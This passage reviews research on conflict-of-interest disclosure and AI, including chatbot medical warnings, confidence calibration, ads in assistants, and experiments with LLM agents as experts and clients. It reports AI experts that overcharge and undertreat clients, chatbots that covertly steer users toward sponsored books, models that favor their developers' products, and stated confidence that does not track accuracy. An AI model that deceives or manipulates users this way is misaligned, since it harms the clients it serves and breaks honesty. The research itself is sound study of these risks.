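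Clients may also follow advice they don't trust. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, offered strangers in Pittsburgh a choice between two lotteries with small prizes. In a pilot test, 98 percent of people preferred the same one. Each client met an adviser who would win a prize only if the client chose the worse lottery. The client could see all the prizes, so didn't need the advice.

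The share of clients who chose the worse lottery rose from 42 percent when the adviser kept quiet about the conflict to 76 percent when the adviser disclosed it. With larger prizes, it rose from 30 to 75 percent. This happened even though clients who received bad advice trusted it less after a disclosure. Clients seem to have heard the disclosure as a request for a favor. They felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. Clients can also worry that refusing will seem like an accusation. *Insinuation Anxiety*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, found this worry even when the law required the disclosure.

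The advisers' own choices fit moral licensing. Advisers whose clients took the worse lottery could pick either lottery for themselves. The better lottery was picked by 62 percent of those who had disclosed the conflict and 33 percent of those who had hidden it. Those who had hidden it may have been trying to convince themselves that their advice had been sound. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant when the prizes were larger.

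Clients felt less pressure when they learned about the conflict from written instructions instead of from the adviser. In that case, 53 percent chose the worse lottery, compared with 75 percent when the adviser disclosed the conflict. Clients also felt less pressure when they could decide in private or change their minds later. A patient whose surgeon discloses a stake in the clinic would therefore be better off going home before deciding. Clients may find it easier to refuse a chatbot because they can't embarrass it, but these experiments involved only human advisers.

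A disclosure can even increase trust. Sah (2023) points out in *The paradox of disclosure* that clients may take it as a sign of expertise. A doctor who mentions consulting for an implant maker may sound knowledgeable about implants.

### Mortgage customers who chose the dearer loan

Clients who do react to a disclosure may react wrongly. In 2002, the US housing department proposed that mortgage brokers disclose what lenders paid them, but lenders who dealt directly with customers wouldn't have had to disclose the same income. Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, tested the proposal for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. They showed about 500 recent mortgage customers the costs of two hypothetical loans, one from a broker and one from a direct lender, without labeling either loan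 as a broker's or a lender's.

In one test, the broker's loan was cheaper. Without the disclosure, about 90 percent of customers could tell which loan cost less, but only 63 to 72 percent could with it, depending on the wording. The share who said they would take the more expensive loan rose from at most 3 percent to between 16 and 27 percent with the disclosure.

When both loans cost the same, at least 95 percent of customers recognized this without the disclosure, but only about half did with it. With the disclosure, most of those who saw a difference thought the broker's loan was more expensive. They probably counted the lender's payment to the broker as an extra cost, although the form already gave the cost of each loan.

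The experiment used real customers but no real loans, and Lacko and Pappalardo simplified the forms so that people would read the disclosure. Many borrowers would miss it in a full set of mortgage papers, so the harm in the actual market would probably have been smaller. Still, a one-sided rule could have driven customers away from honest, cheap brokers.

### How disclosure can hurt the cheaper seller

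Even clients who understood every disclosure perfectly could end up with worse advice. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, model two companies that sell rival products through the same adviser. The adviser knows better than the client which product is likely to suit, and earns a commission from whichever company makes the sale. An unsuitable sale also costs the adviser something, such as a fine or a damaged reputation. If this cost is *w*, the adviser recommends product A when the chance that it suits the client is at least

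½ − (commission on A − commission on B) / 2*w*

Suppose a suitable product is worth 200 more to the client than an unsuitable one, and A costs 80 less to supply than B. Selling A is then efficient whenever it has at least a 30 percent chance of being the suitable one. Suppose also that A's maker pays 20 more in commission than B's, and that disclosure reduces this difference to 8.

| Cost to the adviser of an unsuitable sale | Recommends A from, with hidden commissions | Recommends A from, with disclosed commissions | Efficient level |
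|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 46% | 30% |
| 20 | 0% | 30% | 30% |

The careful adviser in the top row already recommends the cheaper product too rarely, and disclosure makes this worse. The careless adviser in the bottom row recommends A to everyone until disclosure removes most of the temptation.

Disclosure shrinks the difference in commissions. A company can raise a hidden commission without lowering its price, but clients who can see the commission trust the recommendation less and will pay less for the product. All commissions therefore fall, and those of the lower-cost producer fall most.

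Ottaviani says in *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* (Kellogg Insight, 2011) that disclosure is good policy where a broker's future reputation doesn't matter. The article gives the example of the mortgage brokers who sold unsuitable loans before the financial crisis.

The model also predicts that disclosure will lead advisers to make more honest mistakes. When commissions are hidden, an adviser who becomes better informed keeps a larger share of what the better advice is worth to clients. Disclosure reduces that share, so the adviser has less reason to learn about the products.

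### When disclosure does help

Advisers in the coin and lottery experiments couldn't get rid of their conflict of interest, but many real advisers can. A doctor, for example, can refuse to meet drug company representatives. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) had advisers help clients estimate the number of filled dots in a large grid. The adviser knew the exact number, while the client saw only a small corner of the grid.

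When advisers could not avoid a conflict of interest, disclosure backfired again. Their advice was on average 29 dots too high without disclosure and 92 too high with it. In the next experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. The share who accepted the conflict was 63 percent when they would not have to disclose it and 33 percent when they would. Disclosure also raised the share of clients who got the answer right from 14 to 35 percent. Advisers who refused the conflict earned less on average than those who accepted it, and most gave ethical reasons for refusing.

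In a third experiment, voluntary disclosure worked about as well as compulsory disclosure. Advisers accepted the conflict 39 percent of the time when disclosure was impossible, 23 percent when it was voluntary and 16 percent when it was compulsory. But clients in the voluntary version learned when their adviser had chosen not to disclose, and real clients may not notice that silence.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, warn that experiments favoring disclosure often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. In such an experiment, an adviser who knows the exact number of dots can hardly give a wrong number by accident, but a doctor whose judgment has become biased towards a sponsor's drug may sincerely believe in it, and so feel no need to give up the sponsor.

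Advisers can also keep a conflict of interest and avoid disclosing it. Anagol and colleagues found that when a rule required Indian insurance agents to disclose their commission on one type of policy, the agents switched to recommending other high-commission policies that the rule didn't cover.

Disclosure may work better when the reader is an employer, a regulator or an insurer. An insurer that sees the payments to thousands of doctors can compare their prescriptions, which no patient can do. The evidence is thin and mixed. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, patients barely react when drug companies disclose their payments to doctors, yet a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions. If patients didn't cause that reduction, doctors may have changed their habits because they expected someone other than patients to look at the payments. The federal disclosure law, however,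 had little effect on average payments.

A client who learns of a conflict can also go to another expert, but Sah and Loewenstein note that few do, because it takes time and money and might insult the first expert. Getting another opinion from an AI system avoids most of these problems.

### Medical warnings that disappeared from chatbots

AI companies disclose limits mainly through general warnings and statements of how confident the model is in a particular answer. General warnings have become rare in answers to medical questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and looked for statements that the model wasn't a doctor or couldn't give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3 percent for the 2022 model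 to 12.4 percent for the 2023 models, 7.5 percent for the 2024 models and 0.97 percent for the 2025 models.

Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor as a warning. They also used the models through the developer interface, so people using the ordinary apps may have seen more warnings. They report a similar fall for questions about medical images, to 1.05 percent, but their figures for the individual 2025 models average about 10 percent.

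It isn't clear how much patients lost. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which attached a warning to 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health but only 0.3 percent of those about the safety of medicines. A wrong answer about drug interactions can kill, so the warnings seem to have depended more on how sensitive the subject was than on how dangerous a mistake would be. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, DeepSeek's warnings were almost unrelated to how often its answers were potentially harmful.

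Warnings also don't reliably make people more careful. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people respond to a chatbot's medical advice, disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. People tended to perceive the chatbot as confident even when its wording was tentative.

### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A statement such as "I am 70 percent sure" could tell a client much more than a general warning. It is useful only if the model is *well calibrated*, meaning that answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right about 70 percent of the time, and if it gives lower confidence for wrong answers than for right ones.

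Suppose three models each answer 82 out of 100 questions correctly. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Errors found by checking the 20 least certain answers |
|---|---|---|
| 98% for every answer | 0.173 | About 4 |
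| 82% for every answer | 0.148 | About 4 |
| 95% for 80 answers, 30% for the other 20 | 0.080 | 14 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated, but choosing which answers to check by its confidence is no better than choosing at random. Using the third model's confidence, the client finds 14 of the 18 errors.

The numbers in the top row are close to measured results. In September 2026, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average confidence of about 98 percent and was right about 82 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried in other material. Both companies have since released newer models.

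A more accurate model isn't necessarily better at estimating how likely its answers are to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate one wasn't the best calibrated. Two models scored better than the human tester, but several scored worse than a baseline that answers at random and reports its true chance of being right.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether AI models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones when they judge a writer's age. For five of six leading models, confidence either carried no useful information about correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Overall confidence also differed a lot between models, so a high figure mostly reflected which model had answered. The task was narrow, and the result may not hold for tax work or coding.

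Part of the problem may come from training that rewards high scores, which the same paper links to overconfidence and which can also encourage guessing. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of their accuracy, almost unrelated to the confidence they state. When the researchers adjusted the stated confidence to match this signal, calibration improved four- to sevenfold. Clients usually can't see inside the model, so the developer would have to make this correction.

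A client can test an agent's stated confidence by planting tasks with known answers. If the agent claims at least 95 percent confidence on 100 of these tasks and gets 15 wrong, then answers it gives with that confidence are right only about 85 percent of the time on work of that kind. If its less confident answers are wrong much more often, the client can spend most of the checking time on those.

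Even accurate uncertainty marks may not lead people to check an AI's answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on ways to display a model's uncertainty. Marks on individual words made users agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at spotting its errors. A mark on the whole answer made users less confident in their own final answers. Marks on the relationships asserted in an answer led users to click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because the marks made the answer seem already checked. A business that wants its staff to check doubtful answers should therefore send them to a reviewer automatically instead of relying on highlights.

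### Advertising in AI assistants

AI assistants increasingly have conflicts of interest to disclose too. Google began showing ads in its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI started testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). By the end of August, ChatGPT's ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The ads appear on the free and low-cost versions, which Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa study in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026).

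The ads are becoming more conversational. In September, OpenAI announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which chat with users who click on an ad (*Reimagining advertising with AI*, 2026). A language model reads the conversation to work out what the user wants and helps select matching ads (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026). But the system that selects ads is separate from the one that writes the answers.

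An experiment with 2,012 regular e-book readers suggests that this separation matters a great deal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let each reader choose a book from a real catalog, using either a search page or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so readers who ignored the promotion would have chosen a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. "Correctly identified" in the table is the share of the books each reader named as promoted that really were, averaged across readers, with those who noticed nothing counted as zero.

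| How the sponsored books were promoted | Readers who chose one | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides that it is doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

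Letting the chatbot argue for the sponsored books had a large effect, while moving them to the front of its list had little. The warning and labels didn't significantly reduce the effect of its arguments. Fewer than one in four readers who saw unlabeled persuasion reported noticing any bias. The results were similar for all five models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The readers may not have lost much. They were as willing as the others to keep their book rather than swap it for a dollar, and most who had kept it still kept it after learning about the promotion. A randomly chosen novel can also be a good one. The same technique would do more harm with a pension or a medical treatment, where a client may never find out that another choice was better.

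Users can counter some of this steering by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* tested 12 models whose instructions favored sponsored products and found that a short request for a table was enough to defeat the sponsored recommendations. The request is easy enough to try even when no ad is visible.

Commissions tempt a company more than ads do, because it earns money only if the user buys. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said merchants would pay a fee on each sale and that the fee wouldn't influence which products appeared. Users can't check such a promise from a single answer. A researcher could test it by asking the same questions about similar products, some sold by merchants who pay the fee and some by merchants who don't.

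A "Sponsored" label also doesn't cover an assistant that recommends its owner's products, since nobody has paid for the recommendation. *DarkBench* (2025), a test of manipulative behavior in models from five companies, found that some favored their developers' products. Those models are now well out of date, and the test didn't measure whether users noticed. A client choosing between AI products can ask assistants from two rival companies the same question, since any biases should at least favor different products.

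## Letting AI agents act as expert and client

A client can have an AI agent choose the expert, and the expert may also be an AI agent. Two studies put language models into the laboratory market that Dulleck and colleagues had used with students. In the student experiment, liability worked well but verifiability alone did not.

In the first study, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. As in the student experiment, four experts competed for four clients, half of whom needed the expensive service. The cheap service cost the expert 2 and the expensive one 6. A solved problem was worth 10 to the client, and a client who stayed out of the market kept 1.6. Each market lasted one round, so experts could not build reputations.

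| Market | Result | No safeguard | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI clients, AI experts | Clients who bought | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | Efficiency | 27% | 27% | 100% |
| Human clients, human experts | Clients who bought | 66% | 67% | 78% |
| | Efficiency | 61% | 65% | 84% |
| Human clients, AI experts | Clients who bought | 44–50% | 51–66% | 77–78% |
| | Efficiency | 37–38% | 39–43% | 83–84% |

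Efficiency here is the market's total income as a share of the maximum. A market with no trade still has an efficiency of 27 percent, because the clients keep their 1.6. This makes the figures look better than those for the student experiment, which counted only the gain over staying out.

Without liability, no AI client bought anything. The clients expected to be cheated, and they were usually right. When Erlei gave the AI experts no goal, or told them to maximize their own income, they cheated whenever they could. But the clients also missed good deals. Under verifiability, experts told to maximize the two sides' combined income charged 4 and 8 and did honest work. A client who bought from them would have made 4 on average.

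The human experts were much more honest. Only 15 to 20 percent chose to overcharge, and about 30 percent planned to cheat at least one of their four clients. About half of the experts also posted equal mark-up prices under verifiability, compared with about 4 percent of the price lists in the student experiment, but verifiability still brought in hardly any more clients. Wrong prices therefore can't be the only reason that verifiability helps less than expected.

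### Whether human clients were right to distrust AI experts

When human clients had no protection, they were less willing to buy from an AI expert than from a human one. Erlei had told the AI experts to maximize the income of the person they played for, and they supplied the cheap service to every client while billing for the expensive one. The basic version of the model charged 5 for an even chance of getting 10, so its clients made nothing on average. Two other versions, which had seen data from earlier markets, charged 7, and their clients lost 2 on average. Both groups of clients did worse on average than those who stayed away.

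Under verifiability, the basic version charged 4 for the cheap service and 7 for the expensive one, and about 51 percent of clients bought. The version that had seen data from human markets charged 4 and 8, a mark-up of 2 on each service, and 66 percent bought, about as many as with human experts. But it still supplied the cheap service to everyone, and its clients made 1 on average, less than if they had stayed out of the market.

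Liability removed the gap in participation, but experts' share of the market's income still varied. Human experts received about 34 percent. Two versions of the AI expert received about 62 percent because they charged 8 for every repair. The third version, which had seen data from simulated AI markets, charged 6 and received 31 percent. Liability can make an AI expert solve the problem, but clients still have to compare prices.

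### Experts who chose a goal for their model

In the fourth setting, human experts could delegate their pricing and treatment decisions to the model. A large majority did so, and the share rose by 6 to 9 percentage points when they could also choose the model's goal. The most popular goals were maximizing the expert's own income and maximizing the combined income of expert and client. Another 20 percent chose fairness between the two. A small majority therefore gave the model a goal that took the client's income into account. The experts didn't know that some clients would see the goal, so they weren't choosing it to look good.

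The table shows the markets without any other safeguard. Clients always knew which experts had delegated.

| Model's goal | Clients who bought | Efficiency | Client's average income | Expert's average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert, shown to clients | 80% | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the expert, hidden | 66% | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always the expert's own income, shown | 56% | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
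| Always the expert's own income, hidden | 70% | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When experts chose the models' goals and clients couldn't see them, 53 percent of clients went to a selfish model and 20 percent to one that maximized combined income. When clients could see the goals, the first share fell to 11 percent and the second rose to 58 percent.

The selfish model had attracted clients with lower prices, 3 and 5 compared with 4 and 8. But again, a client who paid it 5 made nothing on average. The model that maximized combined income solved the problem, so its client made at least 2, and 4 if the model also billed honestly. Clients who couldn't see the models' goals tended to choose the cheaper expert and get the worse deal.

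Showing clients the model's goal helped them even when every model's goal was selfish. Fewer clients bought, and more of those who did went to a human expert, so clients' average income rose from 1.2 to 2.1. Human advisers who disclose a conflict of interest can respond by exaggerating more, but here the disclosed instruction also shaped what the expert did.

Showing the goals that experts had chosen raised efficiency by about 20 percentage points when experts weren't liable. Liability itself raised it by about 35 points. Under liability, the four versions didn't differ significantly.

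### When the disclosed goal is false or misleading

The experiment guaranteed that the goals clients saw were the real ones. Erlei warns that without regulation, clients would probably not trust such disclosures, because selfish experts would have no reason to tell the truth.

Suppose an expert charges 4 for the cheap service and 8 for the expensive one, and announces that its model maximizes combined income. If that is true and the model bills honestly, the expert earns 2 per client. If the model is secretly selfish, it gives every client the cheap service and bills 8, so the expert earns 6 and the client loses 3 on average. Because lying triples the expert's profit, clients would soon have to ignore such announcements unless somebody checked them.

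An AI expert's genuine instruction can also mislead a client about how the expert will behave. Under liability, the experts told to maximize combined income overcharged 92 percent of the time in the all-AI markets. Overcharging didn't violate their instruction, since it doesn't change the total. The experts with the fairness goal billed honestly 98 percent of the time under liability, but under verifiability they undertreated about half of the clients with a major problem.

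An auditor would therefore have to check that the disclosed text is the complete instruction the seller uses, with no second instruction that overrides it. The auditor would also have to check how the model behaves under that instruction. They could test this with planted tasks at the seller's actual prices, but would have to repeat the test whenever the seller changes the model.

### AI clients that went by price

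The second study, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), used GPT-5.1 for both experts and clients. It covered 600 one-round markets and others that lasted 16 rounds. All AI clients again bought under liability. The one-round markets with verifiability show how clients chose when experts could undertreat them.

| Experts' goal | Average prices | Profit on cheap service | Profit on expensive service | AI clients who bought |
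|---|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 4 and 7 | 2 | 1 | All |
| Own income | 5 and 9 | 3 | 3 | None |
| Fairness | 6 and 8 | 4 | 2 | None |
| Combined income | 2 and 3 | 0 | −3 | All |

The clients seem to have looked at the price level and ignored the incentives the prices gave experts. At prices of 4 and 7, an expert earns more by undertreating, and these experts did. Their clients made about 1 on average, less than the 1.6 they would have made by staying out. The experts with the fairness goal charged more but were mostly honest. A client would have made about 3 by buying from them, but none did.

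At prices of 5 and 9, the mark-ups were equal, so in theory clients could expect honest work and an average gain of 3. No client bought at these prices either, which turned out to be lucky because these experts intended to cheat.

In the 16-round markets, the experts cut their prices until clients bought. When experts maximized their own income and nothing else restrained them, almost no clients bought at first, but nearly all did from the fourth round onward. The experts undertreated every client with a major problem. Clients kept buying at an average price of about 4, which gave them an even chance of getting 10 and therefore an expected gain of about 1.

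In the first study, clients played by Claude refused every offer that left room for cheating, while those played by GPT-5.1 accepted bad offers if the price was low enough. Agents can therefore be too cautious or too trusting, and a person who delegates shopping to one can't assume either.

The AI clients also tended to choose the same expert. In most of these markets, an expert who attracted any clients had about three of the four on average, compared with about 1.5 in the student experiment. The four clients were copies of one model given the same price lists, so they would tend to make the same choice. Clients running on different models might spread out more.

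### Why reputation and verifiability seemed to help in some markets and hurt in others

In half of the longer markets, clients could recognize an expert they had dealt with before. This reduced the market's total income from 15.2 to 9.8 per round when experts were selfish, but raised it from 14.6 to 20.2 when experts had no stated goal. Verifiability had equally inconsistent effects. When experts had no stated goal and clients could not recognize them, it reduced total income from 14.6 to 8.0.

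Both safeguards did little good because reputation works only if clients leave experts who cheat them, verifiability works only if clients consider mark-ups, and these clients did neither. Selfish experts undertreated every client with a major problem, whether or not clients could recognize the experts. Among experts with no stated goal, reputation reduced undertreatment only from nearly 100 to 87 percent.

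But then we would expect small effects, not large ones in opposite directions. Much of the difference seems to come from luck. Erlei and Meub's income figures imply that selfish experts solved 69 percent of their clients' problems without reputation but only 48 percent with it. Since these experts solved only minor problems, clients in the markets without reputation must have had far more minor problems. With an even mix of minor and major problems, clients would have made nearly as much per purchase with reputation (about 0.89) as without it (about 1.05).

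The same correction reverses the result for verifiability. Experts solved 63 percent of problems without verifiability and 40 percent with it, although they undertreated nearly everyone with a major problem in both cases. With an even mix of major and minor problems, total income would have been about 10.7 per round without verifiability and 11.9 with it. Such large gaps are very unlikely over hundreds of purchases if the computer draws each problem separately, so the simulated markets may have shared the same sequence of problems. The results are therefore weak evidence that reputation or verifiability harms AI clients, and it is more likely that both had little effect.

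### How the instructed goal changed the cheating

The experts' goal had a much larger effect. The table covers the 16-round markets with no safeguard and no reputation.

| Experts' goal | Undertreatment | Overtreatment | Overcharging | Expert's income per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None given | Nearly 100% | 0% | 62% | 2.04 |
| Own income | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1.31 |
| Fairness | 2% | 26% | 4% | −0.01 |
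| Combined income | 6% | 9% | 7% | −0.82 |

One sentence in the instructions nearly eliminated undertreatment. The fairness goal led to some overtreatment instead, much as some of the students had provided unnecessary services to even out the two sides' earnings.

Most of the well-behaved experts charged so little that they lost money, and a real firm wouldn't keep an agent that loses money on every round. The exception was experts with the fairness goal under verifiability, who earned 0.85 per round, compared with 0.54 for selfish experts. Clients paid the fair experts 5.80 on average and the selfish ones 2.67. This suggests that honesty could be profitable, but all the experts in a market had the same goal, so the study didn't test whether a selfish expert could enter a market of fair ones and undercut them. In Erlei's mixed markets, selfish models attracted the most clients when goals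 were hidden and experts weren't liable.

### Whether the models were dishonest or playing a game

These cheating rates don't show how often AI agents would cheat clients in real work. Experts told to maximize their own income were following instructions when they cheated. The results for experts with no stated goal are more informative, but those experts' instructions also encouraged strategic play. In both studies, the instructions called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B" and told each model to pretend to be a participant and to "find a strategy to play this game yourself and plan ahead".

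In the one-round markets without liability, the instructions also reminded the expert that there would be no future visits and it had no legal obligation to solve the problem. These reminders could reasonably suggest that the researchers wanted the expert to play to win. An agent that reviews a client's code receives very different instructions, so tests on ordinary tasks, such as Gray Swan's, are a better guide to how often it will cheat. The experiments are more useful for showing how easily a seller could make an agent cheat.

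The experts in both studies also received a correct diagnosis of every problem at no cost, so the results provide evidence about dishonesty but not about honest mistakes. An agent that sincerely tries to maximize combined income will still do the wrong work if it misjudges what the client needs, and the client will be more likely to trust it because it has disclosed that goal.

*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) tested how people decide whether to use AI systems that may be low-quality rather than dishonest. People used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Partial disclosure of quality led to better choices, but even with full disclosure, people delegated less than they should have.

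Much stronger models have since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1, and nobody appears to have repeated either study with a current model. A stronger model might calculate better as a client but also cheat more skillfully as an expert.

The closest related study, *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), used an even older model, GPT-4o. It let AI sellers advertise low-quality products as high-quality ones. The sellers exploited markets that relied on ratings alone. They deceived buyers less when they could back a claim with a deposit, which went to the buyer if the claim proved false. This agrees with the results for liability. But the buyers learned a product's true quality after buying it, so they could always prove that a claim was false, which the client of a security reviewer often can't do.

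### Other ways to exploit an AI client

Sellers can influence AI clients through speed as well as low prices. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested AI assistants that ordered from simulated restaurants and contractors, which had AI agents of their own. All the models strongly favored the first offer they received, so a fast response was 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. An expert who takes time over a quote would lose to one who answers immediately.

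*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position on the page could greatly change how often AI shoppers chose it, and that different models favored different positions. When another AI rewrote a product's description to appeal to these shoppers, its market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average. An expert could do the same with the description of a service, and the client would be even less likely to notice if the work fell short of the description.

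People may not notice that their agent is a poor negotiator. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of employees and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic secretly varied which model represented each person. Stronger models got better deals, and the people who got worse deals didn't notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. An agent that chooses experts is therefore partly a credence good itself, because its client can't see the deals a better agent would have made.

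AI clients can still help when the trap is written in the contract. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) used newer open models to simulate a car rental market where the contract included an extra charge that renters could cancel online. The simulated renters read the terms on 82.5 percent of days but cancelled in time on only 36 percent of rentals. An assistant that could cancel for them raised that to 97 percent, and one that only gave advice raised it to 93 percent.

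The assistants reduced their users' spending by $13.70 per day when sellers couldn't respond. When sellers could change their prices, they mainly raised the daily rate, and the saving fell to $8.70. Sellers could also block the assistants. When renters had to cancel by phone, those with assistants succeeded only 13 percent of the time. Renters' true needs weren't hidden in this market, so an assistant that is good at finding fees may still be unable to tell that a repair is unnecessary.

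A client can test for some of these weaknesses before letting an agent hire anyone. The client can give the agent several invented offers, then repeat the test with the offers reordered, with one arriving early, or with one described more attractively. The agent's choice shouldn't change. To test whether the agent accounts for incentives, the client can include a cheap offer that rewards undertreatment, such as prices of 4 and 7 in the market above, and a more expensive one from an expert who is liable for the result. If the agent picks the cheap offer, the client can tell it to work out what each expert would gain by cheating and, if it can't rule out cheating, to hire only experts who accept liability.
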